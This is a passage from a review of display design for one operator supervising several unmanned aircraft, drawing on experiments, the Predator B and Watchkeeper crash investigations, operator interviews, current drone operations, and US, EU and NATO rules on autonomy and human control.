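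The experiment had no condition without touch alerts, so it could not show that they are better than a screen alone. Donmez and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a cockpit study by Sklar and Sarter (1999), in which people detected more mode changes and responded faster with touch cues than with visual ones. A buzz on the wrist might therefore be a good way to alert the operator to a change in an aircraft's autonomy level.

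In a Cranfield University study, *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) used a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Eighteen students and research staff monitored a simulated autonomous car or drone as up to three other vehicles closed in on it. The location of each vibration showed where the threat was coming from. Participants did some trials with screens only, some with the vest only and some with both.

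In the drone trials, self-rated awareness on SART averaged 16.0 with screens only and 21.5 with the vest, whether the screens were on or off. Workload did not differ significantly among the three conditions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the vest raises awareness without adding workload, and that touch alone is enough to keep people aware of hazards.

The second conclusion is overstated. With the screens off, about three fifths of the improvement came from lower ratings of the situation's demands, which can raise a SART score even when people don't know any more about the situation. The evidence for using both is stronger, because participants also rated their understanding significantly higher than with screens only. They told the experimenters how many vehicles were approaching, from where and in what order, but Wang and colleagues analysed only the ratings, not the accuracy of these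 reports.

A sound announced the danger about ten seconds into every trial, before participants had time to get bored, so the experiment did not test whether a vest can regain the attention of someone whose mind has wandered. Participants also monitored only one vehicle at a time. With four aircraft, a tap on the left shoulder could mean a threat to the left of any of them, so the vest would need to identify the aircraft too.

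### Catching up after an interruption

After an alert brings the operator back to the screen, he or she still has to find out what happened in the meantime. A display can help by listing the changes in a change history or by replaying the missed period.

If a phone call takes an operator away from four aircraft for four minutes, a replay at ten times normal speed lasts 24 seconds. The replay shows how one event led to another, but the operator has to follow four aircraft at once, can miss a change as easily as in real time, and loses another 24 seconds of the live mission. A list of events is quicker to scan and can put the urgent items first, but it shows events without the situation around them. It may also become long, though leaving out changes that have since been reversed, such as a detour that an aircraft has already finished, would shorten it.

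The most urgent items at the In Support autonomy level are unanswered requests, and at Direct Support they are actions the operator has not vetoed but can still undo.

Hart's four-hour sessions provide no evidence on how operators catch up after an absence, because the experimenters paused the simulation whenever someone went to the toilet and told the person afterwards that nothing had happened. Porat and colleagues came closer with their graphs of past readings, which are a kind of change history. Unlike a single reading, a graph shows whether an overheated engine heated up suddenly or over half an hour, which helps identify the cause. The graphs made faults much easier to trace, but operators spent so much time on diagnosis that they could monitor only about ten aircraft, down from at least 15. Porat and colleagues say the graphs suit only mature systems, which have few faults and well-understood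 links between readings and causes.

An overview display could help a returning operator first work out where everything is. Sebalj (2008), in *Single operator control of multiple uninhabited air vehicles situational awareness requirement*, tested one at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Participants supervised four simulated aircraft and decided which to send back when a target on the ground needed another look. An additional display showed where the aircraft were on the map and in relation to each other. With it, participants identified the nearest aircraft more accurately but, contrary to expectations, did not decide any faster. Perhaps reading the extra display took as much time as it saved.

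Sebalj's experiment was about choosing between aircraft, so applying it to interruptions is an inference. A map of current positions shows an operator returning from an interruption that aircraft 2 is over the headland, but not that it should have been somewhere else. A faint trail for the last few minutes and a line for the planned route would show that the aircraft is off its route, without a separate list.

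Operators sometimes create their own overview. When Porat and colleagues gave them two linked aircraft to follow one vehicle through a town, many set one camera to a wide view and the other to a close one without being told to. They kept the vehicle locked in view 42% of the time, compared with 31% with a single aircraft. The second camera would have helped even without this combination of views, because it had a view past some of the buildings that blocked the first.

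### Keeping operators busy and keeping them informed

Chimes and requests to review a plan are meant to keep the operator active, while fault indicators, touch alerts, histories and overviews supply information. An active operator may still be poorly informed. Hart found that people who used the controls more located and destroyed targets sooner but answered the command centre's questions about the mission less accurately (a correlation of −0.50).

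The vehicles tracked targets automatically, and the operators' extra work also apparently interfered with this, because new instructions kept interrupting the planner. Each additional percentage point of time spent on the controls was associated with 0.64 points less tracking, while giving the display full attention was associated with slightly better tracking. A bored operator may therefore do better to watch than to keep adjusting a working plan, though people find it hard to watch for hours.

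Good alerts create the opposite problem, because operators may simply wait for them, as some of those with vibrating wristbands did. Prompts might offset this, but these experiments did not test prompts and alerts together, so it is unclear whether the benefits add up or the prompts just become another interruption. A convincing test would have to last for hours and include a fault that no alert covers, because prompts would look useless in a short test where every fault triggers an alert.

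For now, designers who want both could make each prompt a check that the software cannot do. During a quiet search, for example, the display could occasionally show the latest picture from aircraft 3 and ask whether it shows the right stretch of coast. Answering takes a few seconds, gives the operator a real task and doesn't change the plan. It could also reveal a badly aimed camera that every health indicator shows as working.

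## Accident investigations: crews who misread what the system was doing

A crew that misreads the automation can lose the aircraft. Investigators then compare the flight logs with what the crew saw and remember, and their reports can show, sometimes to a fraction of a second, how a false belief about the system led to the crash. The most useful reports here cover an American border-patrol aircraft lost in 2006 and several of the British Army's Watchkeeper drones lost from 2014 onwards.

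### One lever with two functions

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, injuring nobody. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, explained the crash in a letter to the agency, *Safety Recommendation* (2007).

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. Normally a pilot flew the aircraft from the first and a Border Patrol agent worked its camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could transfer control to the second. Each console had a "condition lever", whose function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft.

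| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Aft | Feathers the propeller (turns its blades edge-on to the wind) | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. That position was right for the camera, but it would stop the engine as soon as the console took over flying the aircraft. The checklist therefore required the pilot to match the levers before a transfer.

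*Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, which reproduces the NTSB's narrative, reports that soon after the pilot began his shift at 3:00, a screen on the first console went blank, then came back with its data frozen. He checked two settings on the second console, but he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist or move the lever. When he transferred control, the engine stopped.

The pilot noticed the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The head-up display on the second console was not showing engine data, because camera operators don't use that data. Another screen normally listed engine faults, but it mixed them with other highlighted warnings in no order of urgency, and the same tone sounded for every fault.

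The first console had just frozen and the pilot's display was blank, so he reasonably assumed that the second console had frozen too. He and a technician shut off the radio link to make the aircraft start its lost-link routine, a programmed flight that began with a climb to 15,000 feet. Recorded data later showed that the second console had been working.

That response would have made sense if both consoles had failed. But the engine had stopped, so the aircraft could not climb, and the crew had cut the link they needed to restart the engine. The aircraft glided below the radio's line of sight, and its backup satellite link had already shut down to save the battery. The pilot's instructor arrived from another building, looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong position, but the crew could no longer contact the aircraft.

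Leaving the lever in the middle was a mode error. Shutting off the link was a separate mistake, caused by a false belief about the console, and it probably contributed more to the loss of the aircraft. The NTSB thought the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly. A Coast Guard crew had done this in 2004 after a similar shutdown on a closely related aircraft.

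The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, who was supposed to be in the station whenever this pilot flew. The pilot had only 27 hours on the Predator B, and most of his unmanned-aircraft experience was on the Predator A, which has no condition lever. But the first two of the 22 recommendations in the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) called for equipment changes that would prevent accidental engine shutdowns and give clear visual and audible warnings of critical faults in order of urgency.

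One proposed change would block the transfer of control if the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. This should prevent the mode error, but a pilot whose first console has frozen needs to take control quickly, so a message such as "Move condition lever forward" would be more useful than blocking the transfer without explanation.

### On the ground at 325 feet

Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone that weighs up to 500 kg. The crew send commands to an onboard computer, which does all the flying, including the landing. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) reconstructs the loss of one Watchkeeper, WK006, at Boscombe Down in southern England on 2 November 2015.

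The landing computer had no wheel switch to detect the runway, so its software had to infer a landing from other measurements:

1. When the laser altimeters read less than 1 metre, the software starts looking for a touchdown.
2. It registers a touchdown when a measure of vertical acceleration, minus the pitch rate in degrees per second, stays above 7 for a tenth of a second. On a runway, the bump raises the acceleration while the falling nose makes the pitch rate negative.
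3. It checks for a bounce, which it calls an "air jump". Once any bounce is over, it classes the aircraft as on the ground.
4. It lowers the nose to press the nosewheel onto the runway for steering.

Low cloud covered the airfield on the day of the accident. At the start of each approach, more than 300 feet up, the lasers reflected off the cloud and read less than 1 metre. The aircraft was also above its planned glide path and pitched down at up to 12 degrees per second to reach it. Subtracting a pitch rate of −12 adds 12, so the total could pass 7 without any bump.

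The aircraft was saved twice by a time limit in the software, which aborted the approach and made the aircraft climb away if the landing sequence did not reach its final stage within 2.8 seconds.

| Approach | Override selected | What the software registered | Messages the crew saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 15:38 | Altitude Deviation | Height under 1 metre | "Land Status Timeout" | Automatic abort |
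| Second, 15:42 | Altitude Deviation | Height under 1 metre, touchdown, bounce | "Air Jump" briefly, "Land Status Timeout" | Automatic abort |
| Third, 15:49 | Altitude Deviation and Master Override | Height under 1 metre, touchdown, bounce, on the ground | "Air Jump" briefly, "Land Status Timeout" | Approach continued to the crash |

Less than three minutes after the second abort, and after talking to the officer who had authorised the flight, the crew selected Master Override to make sure the aircraft would land. This command suppresses every automatic abort. On the third approach, the software classed the aircraft as on the ground at 325 feet, and the time limit no longer had any effect. The aircraft continued down the glide path for almost a minute. At 23 feet, where it should have begun to level off, the software lowered the nose for steering, and the aircraft hit the runway at a 35-degree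 angle.

The crew's screens showed evidence of the problem, but it was hard to interpret. Someone who knew the landing logic could have worked out from "Air Jump" that the software had registered a touchdown in mid-air. Anyone else would take "Land Status Timeout" to mean only that the landing took too long, and an override would look sensible. The system reports the reason for an abort so that the crew can decide whether to try again or use an override, but this message identified the expired timer and omitted the false height that had started it. A message such as "Laser height 0.3 m, barometric height 110 m" would have shown the contradiction directly.

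The overrides were confusing. Altitude Deviation and Ground Proximity had swapped functions, a known problem, so a crew who wanted to suppress false ground-proximity warnings had to select Altitude Deviation. When one of these specific overrides suppressed an abort, the screen still showed that the landing had been aborted while the aircraft carried on landing, so operators had to remember which messages to disregard.

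The crew could still abort by hand with Master Override selected. Any abort also resets the software's record to "in air", so pressing the abort button during that last minute would probably have saved the aircraft. The crew had little reason to press it, because they had just selected the override to prevent another abort. A display that plainly showed "On ground" beside a height of 325 feet might have given them a reason.

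The aircraft had taken off with enough fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five, but the captain reported feeling pressure to land, and darkness was approaching. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) judged the selection of Master Override premature. It also found that the authorising officer lacked the training to intervene effectively and was not wearing a headset, so he could not discuss the problem fully with the crew.

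The inquiry's main recommendation was to change the software so that it could not register a landing while the aircraft was still in the air. The inquiry also recommended protection against false laser readings, advice on planning approaches that avoid the sharp pitch-down, and proper training for authorising officers.

Better messages alone might not have corrected the crew's beliefs, because some came from the manuals. Their cards in the ground station included a procedure for landing in low cloud, and the inquiry found that having it led them to expect a safe landing. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) quotes Air Marshal Dick Garwood, head of the Defence Safety Authority, as saying that the manufacturer's documents wrongly described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft. The manufacturer, Thales, had restricted landings in cloud at its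 own test airfield since 2013 but had not told the Army's operators at Boscombe Down.

### An earlier crash and an opposite mistake

Another Watchkeeper, WK031, had crashed in much the same way about a year earlier, on 16 October 2014, with a civilian crew. According to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*, the system wrongly registered a landing during final approach and pitched the aircraft into the ground. The Register reports that this crew had also selected the override, hoping to land before a storm arrived.

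The Defence Safety Authority explains that Master Override suppresses aborts and can also change the height at which the software starts checking for a touchdown. If Master Override is on and the software finds a fault in the laser readings late in the approach, checking starts at 20 metres instead of 1 metre. WK031 crashed after the software registered a false touchdown in this larger window. A crew could easily take "Master Override" to mean only "land anyway", so the control could list both effects and ask for confirmation.

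The military regulator issued safety advice in February 2015, before the Army resumed flying. But the full *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* came out only in August 2016, nine months after the loss of WK006.

In June 2018, the landing software on a third aircraft, WK050, made the opposite error. According to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019), the aircraft touched down too far along the runway and the computer failed to register the landing. Near the end of the runway, the software aborted the landing and powered up the engine, and the aircraft climbed away to try again. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the aircraft glided over a road into a tree. The investigators thought the aircraft would otherwise have completed the go-around and could then have made another approach.

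Forces News does not explain the pilot's decision. A pilot who sees an aircraft land and then accelerate towards the end of the runway may well think it is out of control. As with a change of autonomy level, the pilot needed to know what the aircraft would do next. A message such as "Landing not detected, going around" might have prevented this if it had appeared early enough, but at 12 metres there was very little time to read anything.

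Two more Watchkeepers crashed in 2017. Janes reports that the first stalled after ice in an airspeed sensor disrupted its flight controls, so that accident is weaker evidence about what the crew understood. However, Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for placing "a disproportionate level of complexity" on the people who fly Watchkeeper.

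### How far the accidents generalise

By 2019, according to Forces News, crashes had wrecked five of the 54 Watchkeepers that Britain bought. In three of the five, the software got the landing state wrong. The crews of WK031 and WK006 had already overridden the automatic aborts, and the pilot of WK050 interrupted one. WK031 and WK006 had closely related software faults, so they are not really independent cases. The share of crashes involving such errors could be much lower for aircraft with a different landing system.

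Accident reports also rarely record how often the same display worked. The Predator's control consoles had locked up nine times in the three months before the Nogales crash, and the NTSB knew of two engine shutdowns after transfers between consoles, including the Coast Guard's. The NTSB does not say how many transfers pilots had made correctly. Two shutdowns in 20 transfers would make the console unfit for use, while two in 2,000 would be rare, though still worth preventing. An experiment could estimate such a rate by giving new crews the messages from WK006's first two approaches and counting how many select Master Override.

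The evidence about what the crews believed is less certain than evidence about what the software did. Nobody recorded the conversation in the Predator's ground station, so the claim that the pilot thought the second console had frozen rests on interviews after the crash. The WK006 inquiry had better evidence because the crew's voices were recorded during the approaches. But its investigators knew how the flight had ended and could study the logs for months, which makes a message like "Air Jump" seem more revealing than it would have been to a crew who saw it for a moment.

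Each of these crews was also responsible for only one aircraft. WK006 had a pilot, a payload operator and a captain in the station, and they could consult the authorising officer. Several people were in the Predator's ground station, yet the NTSB doubted that a single pilot was enough in an emergency and recommended keeping a backup readily available.

Someone supervising four aircraft would have less time to work out why one was failing to land. The conditions for the Nogales error might also arise far more often. The Nogales pilot changed consoles because of a fault, but a supervisor may switch the same controls from one aircraft to another many times an hour, and a setting left over from aircraft 2 could be wrong for aircraft 3.

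## Operators' accounts, current operations and the rules

Investigators study the few flights that end in a crash, but the people who use the displays every day also know about faults that never damage an aircraft because crews have learned to work around them. Cook and Smallman interviewed such people for the US Office of Naval Research to find out what a future supervisor of several vehicles would need (*Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, 2013).

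### What operators lacked

The 27 interviewees were a specialist in unmanned boats, five people from a military test site, 13 from a commercial drone company and eight trainers from a US Air Force facility. Of these, 22 had controlled unmanned vehicles, 19 had operated sensors and 11 had commanded missions. The aircraft they knew ranged from the small ScanEagle to the armed Reaper.

Cook and Smallman interviewed the groups over four months in 2012, using each group's answers to prepare for the next. The first six people corrected a chart of the tasks in a mission. The company's experts then used highlighters to rate how much of each task software did, on a five-step scale from fully human to fully autonomous. They rated the tasks once for current practice and once for a single supervisor about 20 years in the future. Finally, the trainers described what they would need to know from software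 that detects faults.

The experts marked nearly all current tasks as done entirely by people, including everything a mission commander does. For the future, they wanted software to do much of the noticing and assessing, and people to keep more of the decisions. Cook and Smallman had partly prompted the answer about decisions by telling the experts beforehand that a human supervisor would always be critical and that automation should assist people, not replace them.

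The interviewees' complaints about existing displays are more informative:

| What the operator has to do | What the displays failed to provide |
|---|---|
| Notice problems | A view of how readings change over time; alerts in order of importance |
| Judge problems | The context of an alert, which operators had to piece together from separate screens |
| Follow the automation | A clear picture of its modes, of who has authority and of what it is doing |
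| Carry out simple functions | Short procedures; operators had to memorise long ones |
| Move between types of aircraft | Colours and symbols with the same meaning everywhere |

The Reaper is a good example of the second and third problems. Its pilots get an alert when the aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude. Sometimes the aircraft is in a mode that puts speed first and temporarily disregards altitude, and it will correct itself. At other times the pilot has left the speed lever short of fully forward to save fuel, and the aircraft will not correct itself. The alert is the same in both cases, so the pilot has to check several other readings on separate screens.

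The system already has the information needed to tell the two cases apart. An alert such as "Off assigned altitude: speed has priority, will correct" would save the pilot the search. Including the reason matters more with four aircraft, since the supervisor will get more altitude alerts and may start dismissing all of them as harmless.

Operators had devised their own work-arounds, writing on the screens with dry-erase markers to flag important readings and to record starting values for comparison. One trainer said it felt as if 90% of the training consisted of developing and teaching work-arounds. Porat and colleagues later gave their operators graphs of past readings, which served the same purpose as the marker notes.

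The trainers consistently wanted to see the general type and severity of a fault immediately, but were willing to look up details such as exactly how long it would last. This is a useful guide to what belongs on the main screen when space is short.

The interviews are good evidence that these faults existed, especially as Cook and Smallman also visited control stations and watched live training. Nobody measured how often operators misread an alert or a mode, so the interviews are poor evidence of how much harm the faults did. The displays were also those in use in 2012, mostly built for controlling one vehicle, and the interviewees could only guess what supervising several would involve. Cook and Smallman did not ask which layouts people would like, because their earlier research had found that people have poor intuitions about displays.

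### One operator and several aircraft in 2026

Ukraine now has at least one system of this kind in regular use at the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes how the Da Vinci Wolves battalion uses it to deliver cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, which the enemy can jam. All of them appear in one interface, where the operator switches between them with one click and flies a drone by hand only in the final minutes of its mission. A picture released with the announcement shows the drones on their routes, with the home point, altitudes and battery voltages.

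In PACT terms, flight control is at Automatic for most of the journey and at Commanded at the end. The operator's busiest time therefore depends on how the arrivals are spaced. If the manual phase takes three minutes and the drones arrive two minutes apart, the second drone waits one minute for the operator and the fifth waits four. A display that forecast these waits before launch would let the operator space out the take-offs. Once the drones are in the air, the voltage readings help to show which one can safely wait, but minutes of flight remaining would be easier to use. Participants in the Delft relay trial had great trouble judging when a battery would run out.

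Without GPS, a drone's position on the map may be an estimate that gets less accurate the farther it flies. A circle around the drone's symbol could show how far off the estimate might be, which the operator would want to know before taking the controls near the ground.

The Ministry says the battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. Several things could have contributed to the increase, such as having more drones or losing fewer to jamming. The Ministry does not report how many drones each operator handled, how many were lost, or whether operators ever took control of the wrong one. Output can also rise while operators' awareness falls, as in the FleetScape trial, where larger fleets inspected more of the buildings but their pilots knew less about the state of the drones.

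Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns one pilot to a raid of five bombers to save manpower. The account does not describe what the pilot sees or which decisions the software makes. If each release needed 30 seconds of the pilot's attention and all five aircraft reached their targets together, the last would wait two minutes. The unit could avoid this delay by staggering the arrivals or letting the software release the weapons, but automatic release would remove the pilot's last check on the target.

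*Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes the most relevant civil trial, a simulator experiment by NASA and Wisk Aero, a company developing self-flying aircraft. One supervisor on the ground oversaw three aircraft on fixed routes between two airfields near San Francisco. Air traffic controllers used existing procedures to handle these aircraft alongside conventional traffic, and the supervisor talked to the controllers directly, both in routine flight and when something went wrong.

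Experiments on four-aircraft displays largely omit radio work. A controller who calls one aircraft expects a prompt answer, even if the supervisor is busy with another. The display could highlight the aircraft the controller has just called and show its altitude, its route and any clearance it has not yet carried out.

NASA and Wisk measured how quickly supervisors replied, how long tasks were delayed, and the supervisors' awareness and workload, but Ryan gives no results. The two rating scales he names, NASA-TLX and Bedford, both measure workload, so it is unclear how the researchers measured awareness. Reply times would not be enough, because a supervisor can acknowledge an instruction promptly and still misunderstand what the aircraft is about to do.

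The Pentagon wants one operator to direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles that work in different settings, such as air and sea. In January 2026 it launched a competition for the necessary software, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports an official November announcement that the results would become public when the competition ended. The announcement promised a lower workload for operators but did not describe a display.

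One of the competition's aims was to let operators "seamlessly task, manage and understand" the vehicles. Understanding will be the hardest of the three with a mixed fleet, because the same order can have different effects. "Hold" might make a helicopter hover, a fixed-wing aircraft circle and a boat drift. An operator who has just been working with the helicopter could easily expect the boat to stay where it is. Even if every vehicle completed its task, a demonstration would not show whether the operator knew what each would do, so the judges could test this by freezing a trial and asking the operator what each vehicle will do next, as in SAGAT.

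### The Pentagon's rules for weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, applies to armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a cargo drone or a reconnaissance aircraft without weapons.

Under the directive, trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, the interface must give "transparent feedback on system status", and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For the first requirement, the 2023 text gives the example of clearly indicating which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. The older version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), did not include this example and required "traceable" rather than "transparent" feedback.

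The added example is good advice for any station where the autonomy level can change. However, it is only an example, and the directive does not define transparent feedback. A designer could comply with the wording without showing the system's reasons, its uncertainty or how long the operator has to veto an action.

The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do and in exercising "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must also review training periodically so that operators understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions.

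The directive does divide weapons by autonomy, according to who selects the target:

| Category in the directive | Who selects the target | Nearest PACT level for selecting targets | Approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | In Support or lower | Not required if the system has no autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The system, though the operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage | Direct Support or Automatic | Required, with exceptions mainly for defence against urgent or massed attacks and for protecting unmanned vehicles |
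| Other autonomous | The system, with no further intervention by the operator | None, because a PACT operator can always interrupt | Required, except for some non-lethal uses against equipment |

The category determines who must approve the weapon, but the three interface requirements are the same for semi-autonomous and autonomous systems. A control station that let the operator switch target selection from In Support to Direct Support would normally need senior approval before development and again before use, but would not have to show the operator anything extra at the higher level.

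The categories also don't take into account whether an operator or software decides when to fire, which mattered in the simulator experiments. A weapon can be semi-autonomous in either case if an operator selected the target. The super-active display in the MIT scheduling experiment might therefore count as semi-autonomous, even though it fired at cancelled targets when operators failed to veto the attack.

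For weapons that need senior approval, officials must check before fielding that the interface meets all three requirements. The list of checks before development requires a design that allows human judgment but does not mention the interface. Officials might therefore not discover a poor display until it is expensive to change.

The directive also has testing rules that bear on adaptive automation. When an update gives a weapon a new operating state, the Pentagon's testing office can order tests of the system's behavior in that state. Changes to how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. Such tests would be a good opportunity to check whether operators notice the changes.

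These rules may soon change, or may already have changed. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text, so the January 2023 version is the latest whose requirements are certain.

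A defence official also described the directive as stricter than it is, telling NOTUS that a human operator had always been "in the loop" under it when the military used autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text allows weapons that select and attack targets without further intervention once someone has activated them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating and that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

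A defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would require more information than the directive does. Liang reports that it would require "adequate monitoring data" for the people controlling a weapon, a way for them to intervene or stop it, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It would also create a repository of reports on failures and near misses. Such reports could reveal mode errors that operators caught in time, which accident investigations miss. The House version was less specific, and Liang described the Senate version's passage through Congress as uncertain.

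### Civil flights beyond visual line of sight

In the United States, the FAA's Part 107 rules still govern most commercial drone flights. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot, or a chain of observers, must keep the aircraft in sight throughout the flight unless the FAA grants an individual waiver. Part 107 also requires a waiver for one person to pilot more than one drone at a time. The rules rely on direct sight of the aircraft as the main source of information and give little guidance on what a screen should show. The conditions attached to each waiver matter more than the general rules to someone designing a station for several aircraft.

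Part 108, the replacement rule for flights beyond visual line of sight, is close but not yet in force. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reports that on 10 July 2026 the FAA sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, without making its contents public. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that it was still under federal review on 3 December.

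The FAA's 2025 proposal was "performance-based", which generally means that a rule sets the required result and lets the operator choose the method. It would divide the pilot's current job between two people. A flight coordinator would monitor flights in real time and intervene when necessary, and could oversee several aircraft, according to AirData, a drone software company. An operations supervisor would have final authority over the safety of all the aircraft, according to the training company Pilot Institute.

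If the final rule keeps these roles, the coordinator and the supervisor will need different displays. For example, the coordinator needs to know that aircraft 3 will reach its battery reserve in four minutes. The supervisor needs to know that the coordinator already has two other aircraft in difficulty and may not get to aircraft 3 in time. The supervisor could not see this on a display that showed only the aircraft.

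The European Union regulates drone flights according to their risk. Under a 2019 regulation, flights beyond visual line of sight usually need an authorisation based on a risk assessment, for which most operators use SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment). One of SORA's safety objectives is that the interface should present information clearly and should not confuse the crew, tire them unreasonably or contribute to their errors. For less risky operations, an inspection or analysis of the interface may be enough to show this. Riskier operations need a demonstration or simulation, and the riskiest also need an independent check.

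This approach is closer to the experimental evidence than a list of required instruments would be, because a simulation can reveal faults that an inspector would miss on a still screen. Its value depends on the scenarios, though. If the automation never failed in the simulation, the inspector would learn little about how well the crew could take over.

The European and American rules also use the word "autonomous" differently. The EU regulation reserves it for flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, so an aircraft at PACT's Automatic level would not qualify. The Pentagon's definition includes weapons that an operator can override. A manufacturer could truthfully call the same control arrangement autonomous under one definition but not the other, which is a good reason for displays to state what the system will do without using the word.

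### NATO on human control

NATO's 2026 report on military AI is advisory. A research group under its Science and Technology Organization examined "meaningful human control", a phrase that most governments and experts accept as a goal but interpret differently. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the group treats control as a property of people, technology and organisations together, and as something that needs attention throughout a system's life. The report lists 17 possible methods, including design guidelines, measures of situation awareness and training for organisations. Its "bowtie" model relates measures for the individual operator to those for the system, the organisation and society.

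Including measures of awareness is useful because it gives experimenters a way to test "control". An operator who has a veto button but cannot say what the aircraft will do next has authority but little control. The wider levels also matter. The Watchkeeper crews, for example, had an override and used it, but their manuals had misled them about landing in cloud. The group found no universal solution and hopes others will develop its methods further, so the report can help a designer choose what to examine but not decide how good a display has to be.

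### Whether the rules follow the autonomy level

None of these rules or guidelines specifies different information for different autonomy levels. The directive comes closest, with its example about showing who will do what. The European method requires more evidence as risk increases. Risk may often increase with autonomy, but a highly automated flight can be low-risk, and a flight flown by hand can be dangerous.

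Regulators have reasonable grounds for leaving the autonomy level out of the rules. The level can differ between tasks and change in flight, and a rule written for six fixed levels would be awkward to apply to software that combines them. A fixed list of required items could also fill the screen with things the operator does not need. However, leaving the level out means an inspector has no agreed way to reject a display that labels the status clearly but gives no usable warning before the operator's time to veto runs out.

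A rule could cover the difference between consent and exception without naming levels. It could require any system that will act if the operator doesn't respond to give a noticeable warning and show the time remaining and what a veto would do. Regulators could test this by measuring how many vetoes operators manage in time while busy with other aircraft. The time limit would have to vary with the task, since ten seconds might be ample to stop a change of camera but far too short to identify a target.
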